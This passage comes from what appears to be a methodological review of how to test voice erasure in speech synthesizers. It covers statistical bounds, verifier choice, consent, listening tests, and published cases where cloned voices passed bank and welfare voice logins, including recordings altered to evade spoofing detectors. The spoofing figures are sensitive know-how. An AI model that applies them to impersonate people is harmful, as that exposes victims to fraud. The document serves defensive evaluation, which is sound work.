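| Original synthesizer copying the target | Target | The synthesizer could never copy this voice |
| Erased synthesizer copying the target | Target | None: this is the result under test |
| Synthetic speech of unrelated people | Target | The verifier scores all synthetic speech low, whatever the voice |
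| Erased synthesizer copying retained speakers | Each retained speaker | The erasure has suppressed everybody's voice |

An erased synthesizer's failure to match a speaker can show that the erasure worked only if the original synthesizer could match that speaker. The FIDO Alliance similarly requires laboratories to check each fake finger or mask before using it, for instance by showing that it passes a system without spoof detection. An evaluator can apply this check to the original synthesizer's copies but not to the erased synthesizer's, because discarding copies that fail to match would discard the evidence that the erasure worked.

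Synthetic speech in the voices of people other than the target can come from either the original synthesizer or the erased one. An advantage of using the erased one to copy retained speakers, and submitting those copies under the target's name, is that they will reflect any damage the erasure did to the synthesizer as a whole.

The retained speakers need a real measurement too, not an assumed score like the one that Lee and colleagues reported for TruS.

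A fair test should use the same sentences because similarity scores depend on more than the voice. Kim's copies averaged 0.467 on five new prompts about as long as those used to fit the voices, but 0.419 on the 100 test sentences. With a threshold near 0.41, that difference could change many decisions.

Evaluators should decide which speakers to exclude from the reference clips alone, because exclusions based on the resulting copies could remove cases where the erasure failed. Kim dropped 7 of 110 studio speakers because their reference clips were too noisy or had too little speech, without considering the copies. If the synthesizer produces an empty or unusable file, the evaluator should count it as an attempt and report it separately.

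### Verifiers that took no part in the erasure

Training an erasure method to lower one verifier's score may produce speech that this verifier no longer matches to the target speaker but another still does. Choosing settings by that score has a similar but weaker effect. If Lee and colleagues chose TruS's prototype size by comparing similarity scores, this probably made TruS look slightly more effective than it is.

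Using the same verifier to select clips and score outputs can also bias the baseline. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues replaced a target's clip with a stranger's, they kept drawing clips until one scored below 0.86 on the WavLM network. They then used the same network to score the output. This selection excluded the strangers whose voices the network rated most similar to the target's, so a stranger baseline calculated from those recordings would probably be too low. They list independent verifiers among the extensions their work needs.

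Kim handled this better by scoring the results with two unrelated networks as well as one from the WavLM family, since the cloning method adjusted each voice to match measurements from WavLM. On both unrelated networks, all 147 copies were closer to their targets than the built-in voices they started from, compared with 141 on the related network. Kim needed the unrelated networks to show that the related one didn't inflate the results in this case.

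A verifier's training data may also include the test speakers. Wang and colleagues explain that ASVspoof 5 excluded models trained on LibriLight, a large speech collection, because LibriLight contains speakers from the evaluation set. An erasure study can likewise exclude verifiers and detectors trained on data that contains its test speakers.

A fair test needs more than one independent verifier, because networks can rate the same copies differently. Kim's two unrelated networks ranked the 147 speakers similarly but not identically, with a rank correlation of 0.857 (1 would mean the same order), so some people would look safer on one network than on the other. An impostor needs only one service with a vulnerable verifier, so the evaluator should report each verifier separately and give the highest acceptance rate at least as much prominence as the average.

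Thresholds should also be set on separate speakers, because an evaluator who has seen the erased copies' scores could set the threshold just above them and make almost any method look successful. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026), a study of what speech recognisers learn about intonation and rhythm, offers a workable split. It uses about half the data for fitting, a quarter for choosing features or thresholds and a quarter for the reported results, with no speaker in more than one part. The speakers used to set the threshold should resemble the test speakers in language and recording conditions.

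### What 300 failed copies prove

Suppose a verifier rejects all N copies in a test. If its true acceptance rate is p, the chance of this happening in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

Slides from NIST (2015), the US standards institute, give this formula and a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at 3/N. With 10 trials, the exact bound is 26% and the shortcut gives 30%. With 300 trials, both give about 1%.

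The trials in an erasure test are seldom independent. A study might reach 300 by making 30 copies of each of ten speakers. All 30 copies of one speaker imitate the same voice and face the same enrolment recording, so they tend to pass or fail together. A standard correction for equal groups is

effective number of trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of copies per speaker and ρ is the correlation between the results for two copies of the same speaker. If ρ is only 0.1, the 300 copies are worth about 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 4%.

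Making more copies of the same voices doesn't increase the number of people tested. The main results for VoiceBox and F5-TTS each come from ten erased speakers. Even if an erasure worked perfectly for ten randomly chosen people, the formula with N = 10 would give an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate among similar people.

Comparisons between different people are dependent in another way, because the same person appears in many pairs. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated 50 people with five images each, which gives about 31,000 pairs of images of different people. Intervals that treated these pairs as independent were too narrow, and in one example they made one of two equally accurate algorithms look worse. The experiments used faces, but voices have the same problem.

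Their preferred remedy is the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual bell-curve interval when errors are rare. Its upper end is

[r + z²/(2N*) + z√(r(1 − r)/N* + z²/(4N*²))] / (1 + z²/N*)

Here r is the observed error rate, z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and N* is the effective number of trials. For comparisons between strangers, N* is r(1 − r) divided by the estimated variance of r, or half the number of people if that is larger. The variance estimate accounts for pairs that share a person.

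Many speech researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new sample at random from the test data, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the result varies. Each draw should take all of a speaker's recordings together. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) reports that when recordings were strongly related, drawing them individually produced confidence intervals less than half as wide as they should have been.

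The bootstrap fails when no copy passes the test, which is the result erasure developers hope for. No copy then passes in any resample, so the interval shrinks to zero. When a test finds no errors, the FIDO Alliance uses the rule of three. For false acceptances of strangers, it counts the 29,890 pairs among 245 people as separate trials, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.01%. Fogliato and colleagues allow a minimum N* of 122 for 245 people, which gives a bound of about 2.5% under the same rule. The right bound probably lies between these figures, so a count of pairs is not enough to support a claim as strict as 0.01%.

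### The worst-protected speaker

A product can have a low overall acceptance rate for fakes and still leave one person with no protection, and FIDO's pass mark allows this. For each kind of attack, laboratories make one fake for each of 15 people and try each fake ten times, for 150 trials. A product meets the stricter limit of 7% if it accepts no more than ten of those attempts, but all ten could be for the same person, whose fake succeeded every time.

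An erasure report should give the acceptance rate for every target speaker and highlight the highest. This takes far more recordings than an overall rate. If none of 30 independent copies of a speaker is accepted, the 95% upper bound on that speaker's acceptance rate is 9.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 copies per speaker, again with no acceptances, which is practical because synthetic speech is easy to generate. The copies should come from several reference clips, since 300 copies of one clip mostly test that clip.

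The highest measured rate in a group of speakers is partly due to chance. If the true rate is 1% for each of ten speakers and the evaluator makes 30 independent copies of each voice, there is a 95% chance that at least one copy passes, which makes the worst speaker's measured rate at least 3.3%. The evaluator can test that speaker again with fresh recordings to see whether the weakness is real.

An evaluator who wants to say that all ten speakers are safe has the opposite problem, because ten separate 95% bounds give ten chances of being wrong. A simple correction is to divide the 0.05 in the formula by ten, to get 0.005. With 300 independent copies of each speaker and no acceptances, the bound that covers all ten is then about 1.8%.

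When a study erases several people's voices, the evaluator can also submit each copy under the other targets' names. The acceptance rate would then measure how often one target's clip produces speech that the verifier accepts as another target's, which is the concern behind Max-FSSIM.

### Showing that a copy does no better than a stranger

Finding no significant difference between erased copies and strangers does not show that they are equally likely to pass, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. *AegisVox* (2026), a study of privacy in long speech recordings, states that an interval that includes zero does not establish equivalence.

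*Pinhole Effect on Linkability and Dispersion in Speaker Anonymization* (2025) compares two ways of disguising voices, giving everyone the same new voice or giving them different ones. In one test, the equal error rates differed by 2.43 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.34 to 6.44. The paper makes an easy mistake by interpreting intervals like this as showing no substantial difference, when this one allows for a difference of six points.

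To avoid this, the evaluator states a margin before the test, which is the largest excess over the stranger baseline that would still count as success. The erasure passes if

upper bound on (erased copies accepted − synthetic strangers accepted) < margin

A one-sided 95% bound is enough, because nobody objects if erased copies pass less often than strangers.

In an invented example, a verifier accepts 1.5% of erased copies and 1% of synthetic strangers, and the margin is 2 percentage points. The figures assume the recordings are independent and use a bell-curve approximation, which is rough when acceptance rates are this low.

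| Recordings in each condition | 95% interval for the difference | One-sided upper bound | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.7 to 2.7 points | 2.3 points | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −0.5 to 1.5 points | 1.3 points | Yes |

Both intervals include zero, so neither study's difference is significant by a conventional test. Only the larger study shows that the excess is small. In a real test, the evaluator would calculate the difference for each target speaker, then find the bound by resampling whole speakers, or by a method suited to rare events if almost nothing passes.

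How large the margin should be depends on how much extra risk is tolerable, which can't be determined statistically. With a baseline of 1%, a margin of two percentage points would allow erased copies to pass three times as often as strangers, and a margin of one point would allow them to pass twice as often. If both true rates were 1%, a study would need about 1,200 independent recordings in each condition for an 80% chance of meeting the one-point margin.

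### More than one attempt

Callers can often try again after a rejection. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With three attempts, a caller using the copies that passed 10.6% of the time in the earlier example would be accepted about 28% of the time. The FIDO Alliance uses the same formula for a phone that any of several stored fingerprints can unlock.

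Attempts with copies of one voice are often correlated. If one copy fails because the synthesizer has lost the target's voice, the next will probably fail for the same reason. Suppose the 10.6% is an average over ten erased speakers, nine with a success rate of 4% and one with a success rate of 70%. Over three attempts, the rate rises to 11.5% for each of the nine and 97% for the tenth. The average is 20%, well below 28%, but the tenth speaker has almost no protection.

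Correlation also depends on what changes between attempts. Replaying the same file to the same verifier should give much the same score unless the line changes. Using a new sentence or a new random starting point for the synthesizer makes the attempts less alike. Kim found that changing the random starting point alone could shift the word error rate for one sentence in one voice by 18 percentage points.

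For these reasons, evaluators should run sequences of attempts instead of relying on the formula. FIDO's rules distinguish an attempt, which is one comparison, from a transaction, which may contain several attempts and ends when the system accepts or rejects the claim. Laboratories present a fake until it succeeds or reaches the limit of at most five attempts, then calculate the acceptance rate per transaction. An erasure test can do the same if synthetic strangers get as many tries as erased copies, because extra tries raise the chance of acceptance. A stranger with a 1% chance per independent attempt has about a 3% chance over three attempts.

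### What a report should state

- The synthesizer, its settings, the erasure method and the number of speakers erased.
- Each verifier and detector, its training data and any part it played in developing the erasure.
- Each threshold, the recordings used to set it, and the resulting error rates for genuine speakers and strangers.
- The number of people, reference clips and recordings in each condition, with all exclusions and failed outputs.
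- Acceptance rates in all six conditions, from the verifier alone and with the detector in front of it.
- The rate and upper bound for each target speaker, including the worst-protected one, and how the bound allows for related recordings.
- The margin, when the evaluator chose it, and the upper bound on the excess over synthetic strangers.
- Acceptance rates per attempt and per transaction, with the number of attempts allowed.

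## How far laboratory systems stand in for deployed ones

An evaluator who follows this protocol can choose the verifier, set its threshold and read its scores, but usually can't do any of this with the system a bank's customers use to access their accounts. A deployed system like that may accept more or fewer synthetic copies than a laboratory verifier does.

### What changes outside the laboratory

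The operator of a deployed system usually keeps its acceptance threshold secret, and two companies can run the same product at different thresholds. According to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*, the threshold in Amazon's call-centre verifier, Voice ID, could be any whole number from 0 to 100. An acceptance rate for Voice ID therefore means little unless the threshold is also reported.

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner sent 474 synthetic recordings through real telephone calls, which cut out everything above about 4 kHz. Seven open-source spoofing detectors accepted between 1.9% and 3.2% of the original files as genuine, and between 8.1% and 13.8% of the recordings sent by telephone. Kassis and Hengartner had adjusted these detectors' thresholds for telephone audio, so the telephone line may not explain the whole increase. An eighth detector,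 designed for telephone speech, accepted under 2% in both cases.

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists illness, stress, fatigue and background noise among the conditions that laboratory tests rarely capture. An operator may set a lower threshold to avoid rejecting real customers under these conditions, but a lower threshold also accepts more copied voices.

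Many services ask for a fixed phrase. Callers to Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, enrol by repeating "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*. A verifier built around one phrase may score a copied voice differently from one that accepts any sentence, so a test meant to represent a fixed-phrase service should use that service's phrase.

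Limits on attempts reduce an impostor's chances, and so do checks on the caller's telephone number, device or personal details. Like a spoofing detector, these checks can make a service look safe when the synthesizer still copies the voice well. If a voice check accepts 40% of copies but only one impostor in ten knows the customer's other details, about 4% of impostors get in. An erasure test should therefore supply the correct details in every condition.

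A call may continue after the voice check rejects the caller. According to the survey, systems typically fall back on PINs, security questions or a human agent when they lock out a legitimate user. An impostor may get in the same way, and an evaluator who counted that as the voice check accepting the synthesized voice would underestimate how well the erasure worked.

### The tests of Lloyds Bank and Centrelink

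In February 2023 a reporter for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, used a synthetic copy of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. He made the copy from about five minutes of speech with a free commercial service, according to his article, *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI Generated Voice*. The bank's automated line asked for his date of birth and then for the phrase "my voice is my password". The system rejected the copy several times but accepted it after he adjusted the synthetic speech. He could then see his balances and recent transactions.

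A month later, a Guardian Australia journalist did much the same with Centrelink, using four minutes of audio and the customer reference number for their own account. Guardian Australia's *AI can fool voice recognition used to verify identity by Centrelink* (2023) reports that 3.8 million Centrelink customers were using the voiceprint service.

Both tests show that a synthetic copy could pass a live service with a genuine enrolment and the operator's own threshold. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because each involved one person and Motherboard doesn't give the number of failures at Lloyds. Journalists also have less reason to write about a service that rejects every copy, so published successes are a poor sample of all attempts.

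How often criminals succeed is a separate question. In 2023, Lloyds told Motherboard that it knew of the threat and was deploying countermeasures, but had not seen a synthetic voice used to defraud its customers. It also credited Voice ID with a significant fall in telephone banking fraud. This is the bank's own account, and a bank may not discover that the voice on a fraudulent call was synthetic.

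### The same copies on open and commercial verifiers

Controlled studies can measure acceptance rates because they submit many recordings and count how many are accepted. In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) ran the same experiments on Resemblyzer, an open-source verifier, and on Microsoft's Azure speaker recognition service. They set Resemblyzer's threshold at its equal error rate for the target speakers and used Azure's own accept or reject decisions. The table shows the share of voice copies accepted for 20 speakers from each of two collections, with ten phrases per speaker.

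| Source of the copies | Speakers | Resemblyzer | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV2TTS, a zero-shot synthesizer | VCTK (short read phrases) | 50.5% | 29.5% |
| SV2TTS | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 100% | 21.5% |
| AutoVC, a voice converter | VCTK | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| AutoVC | LibriSpeech | 0% | 0% |

Resemblyzer's acceptance rates were a poor predictor of Azure's. For SV2TTS they were higher than Azure's, by a factor of nearly five on LibriSpeech. Wenger and colleagues suspect this is partly because Resemblyzer and the synthesizer's speaker encoder were trained with the same objective. For AutoVC on VCTK, Azure accepted more copies than Resemblyzer did, so an open verifier's results can't be treated as a worst case.

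The ranking of the synthesizers was more consistent, with SV2TTS fooling both verifiers more often than AutoVC did in both collections. An erasure test also compares two synthesizers, one altered and one not, so if it finds that erasure lowers the acceptance rate, that may also be true on a deployed system, even if the rates themselves differ. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two synthesizers, and on VCTK the gap between them shrank from 42 percentage points on Resemblyzer to 15 on Azure.

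Azure's results varied widely between speakers. It accepted at least one of ten SV2TTS phrases for 62.5% of them. In VCTK, it accepted 47.3% of the copies of women's voices and 7.8% of the copies of men's, although it recognised all the speakers' real voices. An erasure study with mostly male volunteers could have made Azure look hard to fool even before erasure.

Wenger and colleagues also tested two consumer services with 14 volunteers, who played synthetic copies of their own voices to their own accounts. WeChat, a messaging and payment app, let users log in by reading out an eight-digit number and allowed six voice attempts a day. Nine of the 14 volunteers (64%) logged in with at least one synthetic recording, but on average only 1.33 of each person's six recordings (about 22%) worked. All of one volunteer's recordings worked, while the other eight who logged in each had only one or two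 that worked consistently.

Amazon's Alexa responded to 62% of synthetic commands as it did to the real voice. In limited tests, another person's voice sometimes got access too. Some of Alexa's acceptances may therefore be due more to lax verification than to accurate synthesis, and the study has no baseline acceptance rate for strangers' voices to distinguish the two.

### Amazon's verifier with and without a detector

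In their 2023 study, Kassis and Hengartner tested Amazon's Voice ID with the 474 recordings they later sent by telephone, and it accepted 69% of them. Five open verifiers, Resemblyzer and four that the researchers built, accepted between 60% and almost 100%. The commercial product fell within the open verifiers' range this time, which is another reason to test against several open verifiers.

Kassis and Hengartner obtained the 69% acceptance rate with a threshold they calibrated themselves on recordings from a research collection, so it is not the rate at which Amazon's customers would have accepted synthetic callers. They also listened to a few thousand synthetic recordings and kept only those they judged good enough to fool a person, which probably raised the rate.

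Voice ID had no spoofing detector at the time. Kassis and Hengartner combined its decisions with those of 14 open detectors and a check on the spoken words, and calculated that a caller with six attempts would succeed 1% to 18% of the time, depending on the detector. When they altered the recordings to mislead detectors, the range rose to between 10% and 96%. The verifier was the same throughout, so nearly all of this variation comes from the detector, which an outside tester usually can't inspect.

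*How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, the University of Waterloo's publicity for the study, emphasises a higher success rate of 99% after six attempts, but this was against "less sophisticated" systems. Against Amazon's system, it reports success rates of 10% for a single attempt and over 40% within thirty seconds. All these figures are for recordings altered to evade detection, whereas an erasure test would normally start with the synthesizer's ordinary output.

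### Official guidance and the shrinking market

US government guidance now rules out voice as a way of logging in. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4; Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, July 2025) states that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The rules cover people who use government information systems over networks, so they don't stop a private bank or another country's agency from using voice.

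NIST requires systems that use the biometrics it does allow, such as faces and fingerprints, to have a fixed threshold that accepts no more than one stranger in 10,000 in any demographic group. They should also accept fewer than 7% of impostors' fakes. After five consecutive failed attempts, or ten if the system has adequate detection of fakes, the system must impose a delay. Users must also have a physical authenticator, such as a security key, and a non-biometric alternative. An erasure study could use the one-in-10,000 limit as a strict operating point, but calibrating the threshold would require a very large set of strangers.

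Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has issued criteria for auditing services against the new edition of the guidance.

Large suppliers have withdrawn from voice biometrics. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* gives 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for the Azure service that Wenger and colleagues tested. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon stopped taking new Voice ID customers in May 2025 and planned to end existing customers' access on 20 May 2026.

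CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* attributes these withdrawals to call-centre voice biometrics always having been a niche product, which many businesses avoided because of its cost and privacy law. If that is right, the withdrawals need not be an admission that synthetic speech had defeated the technology. Microsoft had 80% to 90% of that market when it acquired the voice technology company Nuance in 2022. Support for Nuance's product was also due to end, in December 2025 for hosted customers and June 2026 for the rest, according to Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper*, a competitor's sales page.

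Both services that the journalists fooled in 2023 still offered voice login in early 2026, as Services Australia's instructions and Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* show. The 2023 tests don't show how either service would respond to a synthetic copy of a voice now.

### Testing without access to a live service

Most erasure researchers will have to start with open verifiers. They can run several, calibrate each on separate speakers and pass all the recordings through a telephone line. They can set up the telephone step themselves, as Kassis and Hengartner did when they built their own call centre on Amazon's platform, placed automated calls to it and saved the audio that arrived. Sending genuine speech, synthetic strangers and erased copies through the same line would make it affect every condition equally.

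Testing on commercial verifiers helps check whether a result depends on research software, but access can be difficult to get. Microsoft's *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition* restricted the Azure service to registered customers who worked directly with Microsoft's account teams, and only for the purpose they had registered. Kassis and Hengartner asked leading suppliers of spoofing detectors for access, including Aculab and ID R&D, and never heard back. A researcher who obtains a licence should ask for the raw scores as well as the decisions, because the number of acceptances at one unknown threshold doesn't show how many there would be at another.

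A supplier or bank could also run the test itself. Volunteers would enrol in an isolated copy of the live system, with the same software and threshold but no real accounts. The evaluator would send the recordings under random file names, with all six conditions mixed, so the supplier couldn't tell an erased copy from a stranger. The supplier would return a decision for each file. It could keep its threshold secret, because the evaluator could calculate the error rates needed to interpret the result from the decisions on genuine callers and strangers.

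This would come closest to a real acceptance rate, but the supplier would have a commercial interest in the outcome. An agreement beforehand to publish all results would reduce the risk that only flattering ones appear.

### Permission from the speaker and the operator

Testing a synthesizer on a live account means trying to get into the account by impersonating the customer. A successful attempt can expose private information, and repeated failures can lock the customer out or set off a fraud investigation. In many countries, unauthorised access to a computer system is also a crime, even when done for research.

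The speaker and the operator consent to different things, and neither can consent for the other. A customer can agree to have their voice copied, but only the bank can authorise an attack on its computers. The journalists used their own voices and accounts, so they had the speakers' consent, but this did not by itself give them the operator's permission.

Wenger and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and written consent from their volunteers. The volunteers played the recordings themselves, so the researchers never needed to enter anyone's account. The team kept the WeChat login numbers in password-protected storage and deleted them when the study ended. It also reported its findings to Microsoft, WeChat and Amazon.

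Consent needs more care when testing erasure, because the target speaker may have asked a company to stop copying their voice. The test requires making new copies with the unaltered synthesizer and enrolling the speaker again, and a request for erasure doesn't imply consent to either. Developers can evaluate the method on volunteers and separately ask the person who made the request whether they want their own case tested.

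### When a result expires

Test results can go out of date quickly. A 2015 study found that voice copies made with Festvox, an older speech synthesis system, fooled a verifier from that period more than 98% of the time. When Wenger and colleagues repeated the attack six years later, it still succeeded in 90% to 98% of attempts against the older kind of verifier, but Azure accepted between 2% and 11% of the copies and Resemblyzer accepted none. The Festvox result did not prove that modern verifiers resist synthetic speech, because Azure and Resemblyzer were both vulnerable to SV2TTS, a newer synthesizer.

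Soon after Kassis and Hengartner tested Amazon's Voice ID and reported their findings to the company, Amazon added a spoofing detector, which they did not test. The later product gave each call a separate spoofing risk score from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk*. The 69% figure therefore describes a configuration that Amazon later replaced, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement now that support for Voice ID has ended.

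An update can raise the acceptance rate as well as lower it, for example if the operator relaxes the threshold after complaints from rejected customers. A test report should therefore give the date and, if the operator will disclose them, the software version and threshold. The operator should repeat the test after any change to the verifier, the detector or the way calls reach them.

Keeping the original recordings makes a test easier to repeat and shows whether the system has changed, since the speech is the same. But the recordings made with the unaltered synthesizer are usable copies of the target speaker's voice. If that person asked for erasure, storing these copies for future tests gives others another way to impersonate them. They may reasonably prefer that the evaluator delete the files and make new ones, with their permission, when the next test is due.

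## Whether people still recognise the voice

A synthetic copy that every verifier would reject may still deceive a human listener. Human recognisability is the share of listeners who think a recording is of the target speaker. It depends on how well the listeners know the speaker, what the recording says and what they expect to hear, so it can differ between groups of listeners for the same recording.

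### Three listening tasks

Researchers test listeners in three ways, and the results don't carry over from one to another.

- **Matching two clips.** The listener hears two recordings and decides whether the same person made both. This is close to what a speaker verifier does, and the listener doesn't need to have heard the voice before.
- **Recognising a familiar person.** The listener hears one recording and compares it with memories built up over months or years.
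- **Telling real speech from synthetic.** The listener decides whether a human or a machine produced the recording. This is a spoofing detector's job, and it doesn't matter whose voice it is.

A driver may recognise an actor's voice in a navigation app and still know that a computer is speaking. Voice erasure is meant to change the result of the first two tasks, but it needn't change the third, since an erased synthesizer is supposed to still sound human, but in a different voice.

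### Listener ratings of erased voices

Only one of the four erasure studies, Kim and colleagues' 2025 work on VoiceBox, reports a listening test. The 25 listeners were aged 20 to 45, with good English and no expertise in audio. They listened in a quiet room and rated how similar each recording sounded to the reference clip, from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("very similar").

| Recording compared with the clip | Target speakers | Retained speakers |
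|---|---|---|
| Unaltered VoiceBox | 4.44 | 4.47 |
| After Sample-Guided Unlearning | 1.45 | 3.12 |
| After Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 1.28 | 4.67 |
| Genuine recording of the same person | 3.89 | 3.70 |

The fall from 4.44 to 1.28 is very large and agrees with the fall in machine similarity. Listeners also noticed that Sample-Guided Unlearning had made the copies of retained speakers worse. These results are good evidence that, to people who don't know the speakers, the erased output no longer sounds like the clip.

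The last row shows that the ratings don't measure identity alone. Listeners rated the unaltered synthesizer's copies as closer to the clip than real recordings of the same person, probably because they were told to consider speaking style, acoustic conditions and background noise as well as the speaker. VoiceBox tends to copy the sound of the room along with the voice, whereas another recording of the person may come from a different room or day. After Teacher-Guided Unlearning, the copies may lose both the voice and the room sound, so some of the fall to 1.28 could come from a change in background sound.

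The study gives no rating for recordings of two different people, so 1.28 cannot be compared with the rating two real strangers would get. Like an average similarity score, this average can also hide failures. For example, seven ratings of 5 and 93 ratings of 1 would average 1.28.

The biggest gap is that the listeners were judging strangers' voices. The reference clips lasted three seconds, which is long enough to hear whether a voice is high or hoarse but not to learn how someone tells a story or sounds when upset. Unlike someone receiving a scam call, the listeners also knew they were supposed to compare voices and were not being asked for money.

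The other three erasure studies relied on machine measures. Lertpetchpun and colleagues acknowledge that they had no listening evaluation and list one as a needed extension. Kim and colleagues open their 2026 paper on successive erasure requests by asking readers to imagine their family getting a phone call in the reader's voice, but they evaluate their method with a transcription program and a similarity score, neither of which shows whether the family would be fooled.

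A listening test would have been especially useful for TruS, which Lee and colleagues designed to suppress a speaker's identity while preserving intonation, rhythm and emotion. On acted emotional speech, an automated score for emotional similarity between the clip and the output barely changed, from 0.732 to 0.723. Preserving emotion helps anyone who wants expressive speech, but a relative may recognise a person partly by how they sound when frightened or amused. The emotion score doesn't measure accent or personal habits of speech, so it can't show whether a relative would still recognise the voice.

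### Matching a clone to its speaker

Clones made without voice erasure provide a baseline for how well listeners recognise a synthesized voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' commercial service. They played pairs of recordings to 304 people, who judged whether both came from the same person. The two recordings always had different words, and the listeners didn't know that some were synthetic.

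| Pair of recordings | Median share of pairs judged the same person |
|---|---|
| One person, both genuine | 100% |
| One person, one genuine and one cloned | 83.3% |
| One person, both cloned | 100% |
| Two people, both genuine | 11.1% |
| Two people, one genuine and one cloned | 3.6% |
| Two people, both cloned | 0% |

Listeners usually accepted a clone as the person it copied, though less reliably than they accepted a second real recording. Only 26.6% of listeners matched every clone to its speaker, while 58.6% matched every pair of real recordings. Listeners matched two clones of the same person more reliably than a clone and the original, which suggests that the clones differed from the real voice in a consistent way.

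An erasure study could use the same design. If listeners match 83% of the unaltered synthesizer's copies to the target, a successful erasure should lower that share to the rate for a genuine recording paired with a clone of somebody else, which is 3.6% here. This baseline serves the same purpose for human listeners as the synthetic strangers do in an authentication test. It is only a rough guide, because each listener judged about 40 pairs divided among six kinds, so each person's median rests on a few judgements.

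To make the task harder, Barrington and colleagues paired each speaker with the person whose voice an embedding network rated most similar, with an average similarity of 0.6. Listeners still told nearly nine in ten of these genuine pairs apart. People evidently hear differences between voices that the network rates as similar, but without a calibrated threshold for that network, we can't tell whether a verifier would have confused them.

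When asked how they had decided, listeners most often mentioned inflection and accent. The most accurate fifth mentioned accent more often than the least accurate fifth. Clones seem to reproduce accents well, or even exaggerate them. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes an experiment in which listeners rated clones as having slightly stronger regional accents than the original speakers. An erasure method that changed a voice's pitch and tone but not its accent would preserve a cue that good listeners use.

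### Telling a clone from a real recording

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to label single recordings as real or synthetic. They correctly labelled 67.4% of real voices and 60.8% of clones, when guessing would give 50%. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

In a small follow-up with 30 people, listeners were more accurate on unscripted recordings (median 76.7%) than on scripted ones (median 56.7%), though the unscripted recordings also tended to be longer. Barrington and colleagues suggest that someone who suspects a fake call should keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions.

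Later work found clones even harder to spot. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether synthetic voices sound more human than real ones, as some synthetic faces look more human than photographs. They did not, but clones could sound as real as human voices, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices*. Live Science's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* reports that the clones needed as little as four minutes of recorded speech and commercially available software.

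Practice may not help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

None of this measures erasure, because speech can sound real without sounding like the target. But it means a relative who recognises a synthetic voice probably can't reliably tell that a machine produced it.

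### Listeners who know the speaker

Tests with strangers could overestimate or underestimate how often people who know a speaker would recognise his voice. A wife knows her husband's speech far better than a stranger does, so she may reject a clone that fools the stranger. But she is also used to recognising him through a cold, a bad line or a mouthful of food. After erasure, she might still recognise him from a rhythm or an accent that someone who has heard only three seconds of his voice would miss. His family could therefore give a higher rating than the 1.28 that strangers gave.

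Researchers have begun to study clones of familiar voices. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, recorded pairs of people who knew each other and cloned their voices, to test whether listeners judge a clone differently when the voice is their own, a friend's or a stranger's. They collected ratings from 47 of these people and from 47 others who didn't know the speakers. Kuch and colleagues (2026) gave virtual characters cloned voices that the listeners knew. Students rated a character with their lecturer's voice, and followers of online content creators rated characters with the creators' voices.

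Both studies are mainly about how a cloned voice affects people's impressions, such as their judgements of character, rather than whether listeners can name the speaker. Their participants are still a good model for an erasure test. Evaluators could recruit pairs of friends or relatives, copy one member's voice with both the unaltered and the erased synthesizer, and play the results to the other member, mixed with synthetic voices of strangers of the same sex and accent. They would ask an open question, such as "Do you know this person, and if so who is it?", because "Is this your brother?" would suggest the answer. Listeners who know neither member of the pair could do a matching task with the same recordings, which would show how much familiarity matters.

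Evaluators should choose the test sentences as carefully as the voices, because listeners can also recognise a person by a family nickname or a favourite expression. A synthesizer speaks whatever text the user types, so changing its voice cannot remove these clues. Evaluators should first use neutral sentences, to test the voice alone, and then sentences written as the target would say them, because a fraudster would use the voice and the wording together.

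Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners gave the voices their full attention, while people in ordinary life may pay less attention and be easier to fool. A fraudulent call might also begin with sobbing and news of a car accident, and fraudsters can fake the number on the screen so that the call seems to come from a relative's phone. Fear and a trusted number give the listener reasons unrelated to the voice to believe the caller.

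A test that uses a persuasive story therefore needs a baseline that uses the same story with an unrelated voice. Suppose, for example, that 40% of parents believe a distress call in an erased copy of their child's voice, and 35% believe the same call in an unrelated young person's synthetic voice. The remaining resemblance adds only five percentage points, and the story accounts for most of the belief. Without the baseline, the erasure would look like a failure. Such an experiment could cause distress, so parents would have to agree to a staged call beforehand, which would probably make them more suspicious than usual.

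### Four combinations of verdicts

A verifier and a human listener can agree or disagree about the same recording.

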